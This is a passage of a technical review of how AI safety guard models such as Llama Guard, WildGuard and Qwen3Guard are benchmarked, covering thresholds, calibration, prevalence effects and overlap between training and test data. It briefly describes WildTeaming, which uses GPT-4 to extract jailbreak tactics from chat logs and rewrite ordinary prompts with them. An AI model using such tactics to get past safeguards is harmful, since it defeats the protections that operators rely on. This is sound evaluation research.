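Llama Guard's AUPRC fell from 0.945 on Meta's prompts to 0.626 on ToxicChat. Some of this drop would have occurred even if ToxicChat's prompts were no harder to classify, because AUPRC tends to be lower when a smaller share of prompts is harmful. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are harmful, compared with 48% of Meta's.

The appendix of Inan and colleagues contains enough information to estimate the effect. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 86.4% on Meta's prompts. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the false positive rate:

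*f* = recall × (harmful / harmless) × (1 − precision) / precision

*f* = 0.864 × (0.484 / 0.516) × (0.120 / 0.880) ≈ 0.11

Llama Guard therefore flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts. If 7.1% of prompts were harmful and its recall and false positive rate stayed the same, its precision would be 37% and its F1 would fall from 0.87 to 0.52.

AUPRC depends on the whole precision-recall curve, so estimating how much of its fall is due to prevalence requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUPRC of 0.945 at 48% prevalence. If prevalence drops to 7.1% and the bell curves stay the same, the AUPRC falls to about 0.7. On this rough model, prevalence accounts for around three quarters of the fall. If the researchers tested only on ToxicChat's hand-labelled part, where nearly 13% of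 prompts are harmful, the AUPRC falls only to about 0.78 and prevalence accounts for half. The rest could come from harder prompts, a different policy or noisy labels.

By the same calculation, the difference in prevalence alone should have lowered the AUPRC of OpenAI's tool from 0.764 on Meta's prompts to between 0.25 and 0.4 on ToxicChat, but the tool scored 0.588. Perspective also did far better than prevalence would predict. ToxicChat was evidently easier for both tools than Meta's test set.

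The likely reason is that the two datasets cover different kinds of harm. Most of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data are about crime, for which neither tool had a suitable category in 2023. ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of offensive language from social media, which is closer to what both tools were built to find. Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's tool shrank from 0.181 on Meta's prompts to 0.038 on ToxicChat, and much of the original lead probably came from testing Llama Guard on Meta's own data.

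### A ranking can transfer when the threshold does not

At their default settings, Perspective and OpenAI's tool flagged very few of ToxicChat's toxic prompts, although both were fairly good at ranking them above the non-toxic ones. This could happen if, for example, every chatbot prompt got a tenth of the score that an equally toxic web comment would get. The order of the prompts, and therefore the AUPRC, would stay the same. But a prompt that should score 0.9 would score 0.09, and an operator using the recommended threshold of 0.7 would miss it.

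Perspective's scores give an idea of how much a bad threshold can cost. Inan and colleagues gave it an AUPRC of 0.532, while Lin and colleagues gave it an F1 of 5.3% at a threshold of 0.7. These two numbers can't both describe the best that Perspective could do. If a classifier's F1 never rises above some value *m*, then at recall *r* its precision can be at most:

*mr* / (2*r* − *m*), or 1 where this formula does not give a lower limit

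For *m* = 0.41, the area under this limit is 0.524. An AUPRC of 0.532 is larger, so the F1 must exceed 41% at some threshold, and the recommended threshold lost most of the information in the ranking.

The comparison is imperfect because the two teams may have used different parts of ToxicChat. Google could also have updated Perspective between the tests, and Inan and colleagues took the highest of Perspective's six category scores. The appendix of their paper avoids these problems by applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same prompts used for the AUPRC scores. At that threshold, OpenAI's tool had a precision of 87%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 0.39. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.65. The tool's AUPRC of 0.764 was well above chance, so the low F1 is mainly due to the threshold.

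Newer guard models have the same problem. Lek and colleagues report both measures on ToxicChat for a range of models, with F1 at a threshold of 0.5. They chose 0.5 because operators often don't know how common harm will be and so can't tune the threshold in advance. The table shows some of their results as percentages. The last column gives a lower bound, calculated from the limit above, on each model's F1 at its best threshold.

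| Model | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 89.8 | 68.9 | 75 |
| LLaDA-Guard (Lek and colleagues) | 84.5 | 77.6 | 69 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 83.8 | 70.6 | 68 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 63.7 | 30.2 | 49 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 59.7 | 17.0 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 57.9 | 54.0 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 56.0 | 51.2 | 43 |

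Qwen3Guard ranks the prompts best but comes third on F1 among these seven. ShieldGemma 27B ranks them better than Llama Guard 3 but gets little more than half its F1. For Qwen3Guard and both ShieldGemma models, the floor is above the F1 they achieved, so a better threshold would certainly have raised it. For the others, we can't tell from the table whether 0.5 was a good threshold.

Scores can depend heavily on how the test is set up. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives ShieldGemma 27B an F1 of 72.9 on ToxicChat, more than double the figure in the table. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so testers have to decide how to phrase the policies and combine the answers. The two teams may have done this differently.

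For an operator, a bad threshold is a much smaller problem than a bad ranking. A few hundred labelled texts from the new service, chosen partly from those with higher scores, may be enough to pick a better threshold, but no threshold can fix a ranking that puts harmless prompts above harmful ones. This is a reason to prefer AUPRC, which measures ranking, when choosing a classifier. However, AUPRC doesn't reliably predict how the classifier will perform when first deployed, because that also depends on the threshold.

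### Later versions on the same benchmark

Llama Guard's successors have not improved on its ToxicChat result. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores of 53.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 51.3 for Llama Guard 4, within half a point of Lek and colleagues' results. The two models' AUPRC scores, 0.579 and 0.560, are below the original's 0.626, although a different team measured the original's score.

The successors may be worse at finding toxic prompts, or they may follow a policy that fits ToxicChat less well. Meta rebuilt the policy around a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. The categories in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* cover defamation, elections and bad professional advice, but none covers ordinary insults, profanity or jailbreak attempts. A prompt that ToxicChat's labellers marked toxic for rudeness can therefore be safe under this policy.

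Meta has also stopped making the kind of comparison it made in 2023. In *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta warns that each model is expected to do better on datasets whose policy resembles its own, and calls for industry standards. For this reason, the Llama Guard 4 page leaves out rival models. It reports only an in-house test, in which the model caught 69% of harmful English responses and flagged 11% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 61%. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves users with no score from Meta on data that Meta did not choose and label.

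### Whether guard models know when they are wrong

Thresholds would transfer better if scores meant the same thing everywhere. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They took the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" (or whatever pair of words the model uses), rescaled them to add up to 1, and treated the higher one as the model's confidence. They then sorted the verdicts into 15 groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

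ECE = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model is 95% confident in every verdict and right 80% of the time, its ECE is 15%.

On ToxicChat, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.0% for the original Llama Guard, 15.9% for version 2 and 14.5% for version 3. Liu and colleagues regard anything over 10% as poor. The classifiers were usually overconfident. On another set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, including many of the wrong ones. WildGuard was poorly calibrated even on a set of jailbreak prompts that it classified accurately, with an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%.

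The original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.1% on HarmBench, one of the worst results. All 239 prompts in that test are harmful, but the model classified most of them as safe with high confidence. Some of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, and Llama Guard's policy had no category for copyright. When a benchmark and a classifier follow different policies, calibration error therefore includes the disagreement between them, as F1 does.

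A low ECE can also be nearly meaningless when harmful prompts are rare. In the version of ToxicChat that Liu and colleagues used, 87.3% of prompts are harmless. A classifier that called every prompt safe with 87.3% confidence would have an ECE of zero but detect no harmful prompts. ShieldGemma 27B comes close to this in the results of Lek and colleagues, with an ECE of 4.2% and an F1 of 30.2% on ToxicChat.

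Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that don't require retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes all its verdicts less (or more) confident. It needs labelled data to set the constant.
- Contextual calibration gives the model an empty input, such as a space, and treats its answer as a bias to remove. If the model calls a space "safe" with 90% probability, the method raises the odds of "unsafe" ninefold for every text.
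- Batch calibration does the same with the model's average answer over a batch of unlabelled texts.

When there are only two possible verdicts, contextual calibration, batch calibration and temperature scaling do not change the order in which a model ranks texts. The first two amount to moving the threshold, while temperature scaling does not change verdicts made at a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on ToxicChat, in per cent.

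| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 11.0 | 11.3 | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 16.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| WildGuard | 19.8 | 19.1 | 39.0 | 23.8 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average error of five of the six models they tested on prompts. On ToxicChat it made three of these four models worse, probably because the share of harmful prompts differs between datasets. These models classify an empty input as safe, so the method pushes every verdict towards "unsafe". WildGuard, for example, gave a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This helps on benchmarks such as HarmBench, where everything is harmful, but makes results worse where most prompts are harmless.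 The prompts on a real service are much more like those in ToxicChat than those in HarmBench.

Temperature scaling did little to reduce the error here, but the researchers had set its constant using 450 hand-written prompts from an unrelated test. It reduced the error more in a separate experiment, where they used 100 labelled examples from the same collection as the test data.

Work from 2026 has tried to build calibration into training. LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting one word. Its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 8.8% over seven datasets, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. *UniGuard* (2026) penalises miscalibration during training, then uses development data to set a confidence threshold. The model passes cases below that threshold to a person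 or a stronger model. On new kinds of input, the version trained with the penalty could still decide substantially more cases by itself than the version trained without it.

Adding a second model to check the first has worked less well so far. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. On 13 datasets held out from their training, their predictions were more accurate than assuming that every verdict is right, but even the best calibrated model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 21%.

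## WildGuard and later models: training data that overlaps the test data

Meta labelled its own training data for Llama Guard, so ToxicChat was new to the model. Later developers have mostly trained on public data, much of it from the same few datasets that they also use as tests. To judge how far a score supports a claim to generalise, a reader has to compare the model's benchmarks with its training sets.

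### What went into WildGuard

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an open guard model that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response refuses the request. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply may or may not be a refusal. For example, a chatbot asked "How to kill a Python process?" might explain the command or decline to discuss violence. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, on 86,759 items.

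| Kind of training item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts, some with responses | 40,356 | 47% |
| Synthetic direct prompts, some with responses | 31,523 | 36% |
| Prompts written by people for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
| Examples written to cover difficult kinds of response | 3,501 | 4% |
| Real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | 1,888 | 2% |

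OpenAI's moderation tool labeled half of the real prompts harmful and half harmless. The harmful ones are therefore of kinds that the tool already catches.

The largest group, nearly half of the training set, also draws on the chat logs. A method called WildTeaming uses GPT-4 to extract jailbreak tactics from prompts in the two logs, then rewrites ordinary prompts using two to seven of those tactics. The rewritten prompts imitate real jailbreaks without copying them.

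The prompts written by people come from two Anthropic collections: the red-team data that Meta also used, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people compared a chatbot's replies. Of these prompts, 3,099 are in the training set of Aegis, NVIDIA's safety dataset. Rao and colleagues relabelled them with GPT-4.

### A human-labelled test from the same pipeline

For their test set, Rao and colleagues set aside about 1,700 synthetic prompts with responses. Three people judged each one, and the majority decided each label. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was moderate for harmful prompts (0.55) and harmful responses (0.50), and better for refusals (0.72). The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This check can't catch mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators share.

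WildGuard reached an F1 of 88.9% on prompts, compared with 87.9% for GPT-4 and 70.9% for Llama Guard 2. Humans assigned the labels, but the same methods produced the training and test prompts, so this is still a held-out split.

A demonstration in the paper has a similar limit. Using WildGuard as a filter cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts against the chatbot Tulu 2 from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%. The jailbreaks came from WildJailbreak, a dataset released with WildTeaming.

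### Which outside benchmarks were new to WildGuard

Rao and colleagues also report results on ten public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table gives F1 scores as percentages and the closest link to WildGuard's training data.

| Benchmark | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Link to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set, prompts | 72.1 | 70.5 | None described |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 100 | None described |
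| HarmBench, prompts | 98.9 | 100 | None described |
| HarmBench, responses | 86.3 | 86.1 | None described |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 70.8 | 68.3 | Same website as LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Aegis, prompts | 89.4 | 84.4 | Includes Aegis training prompts |
| BeaverTails, responses | 84.4 | 86.1 | Many prompts share an Anthropic source |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 64.2 | 67.9 | Uses the same prompts as BeaverTails |
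| XSTest, responses | 94.7 | 91.3 | Includes prompts modelled on XSTest |
| XSTest, refusals | 92.8 | 98.1 | Includes prompts modelled on XSTest |

XSTest checks for excessive caution, and many of its prompts sound dangerous but are harmless. Its prompts are not in the training set, but Rao and colleagues generated harmless training prompts from its ten categories. They also wrote training responses to fix errors that an early version of their classifier made on replies to XSTest-style questions. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but it makes XSTest a poor test of how well the classifier works on unfamiliar data.

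The links matter for the paper's comparison with GPT-4. WildGuard's average over the five prompt benchmarks is 86.1, which is 1.5 points higher than GPT-4's. Without Aegis, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points. Without ToxicChat as well, the two averages are identical, at 90.2. (GPT-4's training data is undisclosed, so it could have met any of these benchmarks.)

Of the three remaining prompt benchmarks, only the OpenAI set contains harmless prompts and can therefore reveal false alarms. WildGuard ranked fifth of seven tools on that set, behind OpenAI's own tool, both Llama Guard models and one version of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard.

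### Two datasets from one website

WildGuard was not trained on ToxicChat, but some of its training data came from the same website through LMSYS-Chat-1M. Lin and colleagues sampled ToxicChat's prompts from the Vicuna demo between 30 March and 12 April 2023, and LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023. The periods overlap by up to 12 days, so some conversations could be in both datasets. Even without copies, the two share an audience, a chatbot and the jailbreaking methods popular that spring. A model trained on one and tested on the other is therefore tested on a different dataset from the same source.

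Rao and colleagues measured how much the real prompts helped by removing all 1,888 and retraining. F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. The average over the five prompt benchmarks fell by 2.2 points. ToxicChat accounts for about 2.1 of those, so the other four hardly changed on average. F1 on WildGuard's own test set fell by 0.2 points.

Copied prompts are unlikely to explain a change this large. OpenAI's tool flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and WildGuard's training set has only 944 harmful prompts from the two logs combined. Even if all 362 toxic prompts in ToxicChat's test half were among the flagged conversations, 944 prompts drawn at random from those conversations would include about six of them. The number could be higher if users pasted the same jailbreak many times.

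More likely, the model learned from the real prompts what people type to chatbots, including harmless requests that a model trained on synthetic text might flag. It might have learned the same from any chatbot's prompts. WildChat comes from a different website, so retraining with WildChat prompts alone would show how much of the gain depends on the shared source.

### Ways of finding duplicates

There seems to be no published count of the prompts that LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat share. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, come closest, with a check of word overlap between ToxicChat, WildGuard's data and Aegis 2.0. They use Jaccard similarity, which treats each prompt as a set of words:

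Jaccard similarity = words in both prompts / words in either prompt

Without common words such as "a" and "about", "write a story about a dragon" and "write a poem about a dragon" share two of their four distinct words and score 0.5. For each test prompt, Islam and Surdeanu recorded the highest score against any training prompt. They repeated the check with pairs of adjacent words, which partly accounts for word order. The table shows the share of test prompts that scored at least 0.9.

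| Training data | Test data | Single words | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Aegis 2.0 | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToxicChat | WildGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that overlap is low, because most test prompts score below 0.3. But about one in ten Aegis 2.0 test prompts has a near copy in WildGuard's training set, probably because both datasets draw on HH-RLHF. If a classifier would otherwise get 80% of those prompts right and the copies raise that to 100%, its accuracy on the whole test set rises by about two points, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

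WildGuard's training data contains fewer near copies of ToxicChat examples than Aegis 2.0 does, which is further evidence that these copies did little to raise WildGuard's score. The result is weaker evidence about models trained on far more of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Word overlap misses paraphrases. *ExpGuard* instead used a model called Sentence-BERT to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed texts with a similarity above 0.9. Rao and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way to estimate Jaccard similarity in large collections, on their synthetic harmful prompts. Both papers describe these steps as removing repetition from their own data. The same tools could compare a training set with every benchmark in the same paper.

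### What later guard models trained on

Other models have also been trained on WildGuard's training set. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined it with training data from Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and had GPT-4o write reasoning for each label. They trained GuardReasoner to produce such reasoning before its verdict. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) reused that collection for CoLaGuard, which reasons internally instead of in text.

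*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, July 2025) trained a small model, with 300 million parameters, on ToxicChat, WildGuard and SALAD-Bench. Islam and Surdeanu (February 2026) built LEG, whose largest version is about the same size, and trained separate copies on ToxicChat, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0.

Other developers left ToxicChat out of their training data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) translated WildGuard's data into 16 other languages and added about 430,000 samples from the two chat logs. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on public datasets and synthetic conversations.

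| Model | ToxicChat training half | LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat prompts | Training data from WildGuard, Aegis or BeaverTails | Tests on datasets it trained on | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, MD-Judge (2024) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| WildGuard (2024) | No | 1,888 | WildGuard, Aegis | WildGuard, Aegis | ToxicChat, OpenAI, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, XSTest |
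| GuardReasoner (2025) | Yes | Through WildGuard | All three | ToxicChat, WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails | OpenAI, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, SafeRLHF, XSTest |
| PolyGuard (2025) | No | About 430,000 | WildGuard | WildGuard, translated | ToxicChat, OpenAI, BeaverTails and others |
| Apple's small model (2025) | Yes | Through WildGuard | WildGuard | ToxicChat, WildGuard | OpenAI, HarmBench |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 (2025) | No | Through WildGuard | All three | WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails | ToxicChat, OpenAI, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, SafeRLHF, XSTest |
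| LEG (2026) | One copy | Through WildGuard, one copy | WildGuard or Aegis 2.0, one copy each | One of ToxicChat, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 | The other two |
| ExpGuard (2026) | No | Up to 8,859 | Aegis 2.0 | ExpGuard, Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat, OpenAI, HarmBench, WildGuard, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, XSTest |
| CoLaGuard (2026) | Yes | Through WildGuard | All three | ToxicChat, WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails | OpenAI, HarmBench, SafeRLHF, XSTest |

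Some datasets presented as out-of-domain tests are not new sources for the models tested on them. Nandwana and colleagues list ToxicChat and SafeRLHF as out-of-domain tests of Roblox Guard, but they trained it on 99,481 examples from BeaverTails, which shares its prompts with SafeRLHF. They also used 48,783 standalone prompts from WildGuard, the full number in that dataset, so the real chat prompts must be among them. Kumar and colleagues also describe ToxicChat as out-of-distribution for PolyGuard, although PolyGuard's training data includes hundreds of thousands of chat-log samples.

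The overlap is less certain for Apple's model. Ilin and colleagues list the OpenAI and HarmBench sets as data for both training and testing, but the mixture they describe for the final model includes neither.

A strong score can be impossible to interpret when a model's training data is undisclosed. MD-Judge, which classifies responses, scored an F1 of 86.7 on BeaverTails in Rao and colleagues' tests, second only to a model trained on BeaverTails. MD-Judge's training data reportedly includes public datasets, but BeaverTails may or may not be one of them.

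### Does training on ToxicChat raise the score?

The next table separates the models trained on ToxicChat from those that were not. Scores are F1 percentages from the developers' papers, except Aegis-Guard's, which Rao and colleagues measured.

| Model | Trained on ToxicChat | Test prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | 2,853 | 78.8 |
| LEG large, ToxicChat copy | Yes | Probably about 5,080 | 78.6 |
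| CoLaGuard 8B | Yes | 2,853 | 75.3 |
| Apple's small model, before final tuning | Yes | Not stated | 68.6 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | No | Not stated | 79.1 |
| ExpGuard | No | 2,853 | 74.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | No | 2,853 | 73.0 |
| WildGuard | No | 2,853 | 70.8 |
| LEG large, Aegis 2.0 copy | No | Probably about 5,080 | 70.0 |
| LEG large, WildGuard copy | No | Probably about 5,080 | 61.7 |

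The ranges overlap, and Roblox Guard has the highest score without training on ToxicChat. But these models differ in size, base model and amount of data, so the overlap does not show that training on ToxicChat is useless. LEG provides a controlled comparison by training copies of the same model with the same method on different datasets. On ToxicChat, the copy trained on ToxicChat scored 9 points higher than the copy trained on Aegis 2.0 and 17 points higher than the copy trained on WildGuard.

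GuardReasoner's results also show how much one familiar benchmark can affect an average. Liu, Gao and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of prompts, which gives GuardReasoner 8B an average of 81.1 for prompts and WildGuard 78.0, a lead of 3.1 points. ToxicChat supplies 41% of the prompts, so GuardReasoner's 8-point lead there adds 3.3 points to its overall lead. On the other five benchmarks combined, GuardReasoner did slightly worse than WildGuard.

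Liu, Gao and colleagues report an F1 of 78.8 for GuardReasoner 8B on ToxicChat, while Islam and Surdeanu report 74.8. The scores probably differ because Islam and Surdeanu used the whole test half. Their reported share of unsafe prompts, under 7%, suggests that they did.

PolyGuard is not in the table because Kumar and colleagues report only recall on ToxicChat. They report 23.2% for Llama Guard 2. Rao and colleagues give that model an F1 of 47.1, which requires a recall of at least 31% even with perfect precision, so the two teams must have tested it differently.

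Copying scores from earlier papers can introduce errors too. Sai and colleagues list Llama Guard 3 at 99.5 on Aegis and 68.5 on WildGuard's test. The averages in *GuardReasoner* imply that these are Llama Guard 3's SimpleSafetyTests score and overall average, and that the correct scores are about 71 on Aegis and 76 on WildGuard's test.

### The case for training on the benchmark's other half

A company that wants to moderate a chatbot has good reason to train its classifier on ToxicChat's training half, which contains real prompts with mostly careful labels. This is the most relevant data for a classifier meant to handle prompts like those typed into the Vicuna demo. Markov and colleagues likewise got their largest improvement by adding labelled examples of the traffic they wanted to moderate.

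When a classifier has been trained on ToxicChat, a high ToxicChat score no longer shows that it can handle a source it has not seen. Its training data came from the same two weeks of the same demo as the test data, and the same four people labelled both for toxicity. A company with a different chatbot would get the equivalent benefit by labelling its own traffic and training the classifier on it. The published score is closer to a forecast of how the classifier could perform after that work than before it.

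Liu, Gao and colleagues present generalisation as one of GuardReasoner's three main advantages. Their paper includes the OpenAI set and HarmBench, so Islam and Surdeanu overstate their objection when they say it has no out-of-domain evaluation. But the results on those prompts are unimpressive. GuardReasoner 8B scored 72.0 on the OpenAI set, against 72.1 for WildGuard and 81.4 for GPT-4, and 91.9 on HarmBench, against 98.9 for WildGuard.

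To keep the test informative without making the product less useful, developers can release a model trained on all their data and also publish the ToxicChat score of a copy trained without ToxicChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. For a model the size of LEG, the extra training run takes very little compute.

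## Qwen3Guard: one model scored under conflicting definitions of harm

Even when a model was not trained on a benchmark, its score depends on how the benchmark's labels define harm. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Alibaba's Qwen Team released in September 2025, shows directly how much the definition can affect scores. It has a strict setting and a loose one, and the developers published scores for both. With the same weights and test texts, the strict setting scores far higher than the loose one on some benchmarks and far lower on others.

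### A third label for borderline texts

Most guard models label texts "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or the application. Strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

The model was trained on 1.19 million examples, of which 41% were prompts and 59% were responses. People labelled some of them, and language models wrote many of the rest. The developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Several Qwen models then voted on the unlabelled examples, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the data collection without naming any public datasets, so readers can't tell whether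 any of the benchmarks below share a source with the training data.

Few of these examples carried the controversial label at first. The developers produced more of them from disagreements between models:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a strict model and a loose model on A, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Run both models on B, and label a text controversial wherever their verdicts conflict.
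4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Each model labels only the half it did not train on, so it can't repeat memorised labels. The developers later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to clean up the labels in a similar way.

Changing the proportions works because a model that has seen more safe examples needs stronger evidence before it calls a text unsafe. In the ideal case, doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds the model gives to "unsafe". A text at 60% falls to 43% and becomes safe, while a text at 90% falls only to 82% and stays unsafe. (The developers write that their strict model received the extra safe examples, which contradicts their own finding that such examples make a model more permissive. They probably swapped the two names.)

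The controversial label therefore marks texts near the model's own boundary between safe and unsafe. Nobody checked these texts against two written policies, so we don't know whether the label picks out the cases on which real policies differ.

### Scores that move in opposite directions

The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the largest Qwen3Guard model and two competing models on seven sets of English prompts. The last row gives the average of each column.

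| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI's set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 80.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| WildGuard's test | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
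| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raises the score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and 12.5 on OpenAI's set, but lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. The two modes differ only in how they treat controversial texts. Testing strict mode on ToxicChat alone might have suggested that Qwen3Guard handles real chatbot prompts no better than WildGuard. The loose mode result shows that the model could tell most of the toxic prompts from the harmless ones, but that strict mode's cut-off was wrong for this dataset.

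Lek and colleagues' results fit this reading, since Qwen3Guard had a much higher AUPRC than WildGuard on ToxicChat but a slightly lower F1.

### How annotators labelled the controversial texts

The two F1 scores also limit how many of the controversial texts the benchmark's annotators can have called harmful. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, plus the controversial texts. With *s* for the strict F1 and *l* for the loose F1, both as fractions, the limit on the harmful share is:

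limit = *s*(1 − *l*) / (2 − *s* − *l*)

The share is at most this limit if loose mode scores higher, and at least this limit if strict mode does. The formula gives 25% for ToxicChat, 26% for OpenAI's set and 67% for Aegis. Annotators therefore called at most about a quarter of the controversial texts harmful in the first two datasets, and at least two thirds in Aegis.

The developers attribute the pattern to differences in policy: they describe Aegis as strict and OpenAI's set as permissive. Some of the written rules do conflict. Qwen3Guard's policy covers advice on stealing and hacking, but OpenAI's 2022 policy had no category for advice on committing crimes. Qwen3Guard's policy also has a very broad category for sexual references, while OpenAI's exempted sex education. A model that follows Qwen3Guard's policy correctly will therefore appear to make mistakes when scored against OpenAI's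 labels.

A difference in prevalence is a second possible explanation, which the developers don't consider. Borderline texts are more likely to be harmful in a dataset where harm is common, even if the rules stay the same. In OpenAI's set, 31% of all texts are harmful. Suppose a quarter of the borderline texts are. If the overall share rose to 65% and nothing else changed, about 58% of the borderline texts would be harmful. A much higher prevalence in Aegis could explain much of the gap.

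The developers also plot precision and recall, and observe that WildGuard fits Aegis well but flags too much in OpenAI's dataset. Precision also depends on how much of a dataset is harmful, so false positive rates would have been better evidence. Under either explanation, a model that recognises harm quite well can get a low F1 on a held-out dataset because its cut-off is badly placed.

### What the published average measures

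*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average of 90.0 over the seven benchmarks, three points ahead of PolyGuard. According to a note under the table, this average uses the better mode on each benchmark. With one fixed mode, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard and slightly above WildGuard.

Picking the better mode for a benchmark requires that benchmark's labels. The other models had one setting each, and some would probably have scored higher with a threshold chosen separately for every benchmark.

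An experiment with the 4B model tests the effect of the third label. A version trained with only "safe" and "unsafe" averages 85.8 on the same seven benchmarks. A version with the controversial label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode is chosen for each benchmark. The whole gain came from choosing the mode, since neither mode alone scored higher than the two-label version.

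The developers have a reasonable case for offering that choice. Safety policies vary between cultures and applications, and operators differ in how they want prompts checked. Some take what the developers call a "trust-but-verify" approach, letting borderline prompts through because they expect the chatbot to answer safely. Others prefer to stop risky prompts before the chatbot sees them. No single cut-off suits both kinds of operator, and a model tested at one cut-off loses marks on benchmarks whose labels follow the other approach.

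The average of 90.0 is thus an estimate for users who already know which mode fits their policy. Others can guess by comparing Alibaba's written policy with their own, but they should expect an average closer to 86 on this mix of benchmarks.

Labelling a small sample of controversial texts would help operators a great deal, because only those texts affect the choice between strict and loose mode. Strict mode gives the higher F1 if the share of controversial texts that are harmful exceeds half the loose-mode F1. If loose mode has an F1 of about 80%, the break-even share is 40%. A random sample of 100 controversial texts estimates the share to within about ten points, which is enough to distinguish a quarter from two thirds. Operators who worry much more about missed harm than about false alarms might choose strict mode even below the break-even share, since F1 does not reflect that preference.

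### Responses and political content

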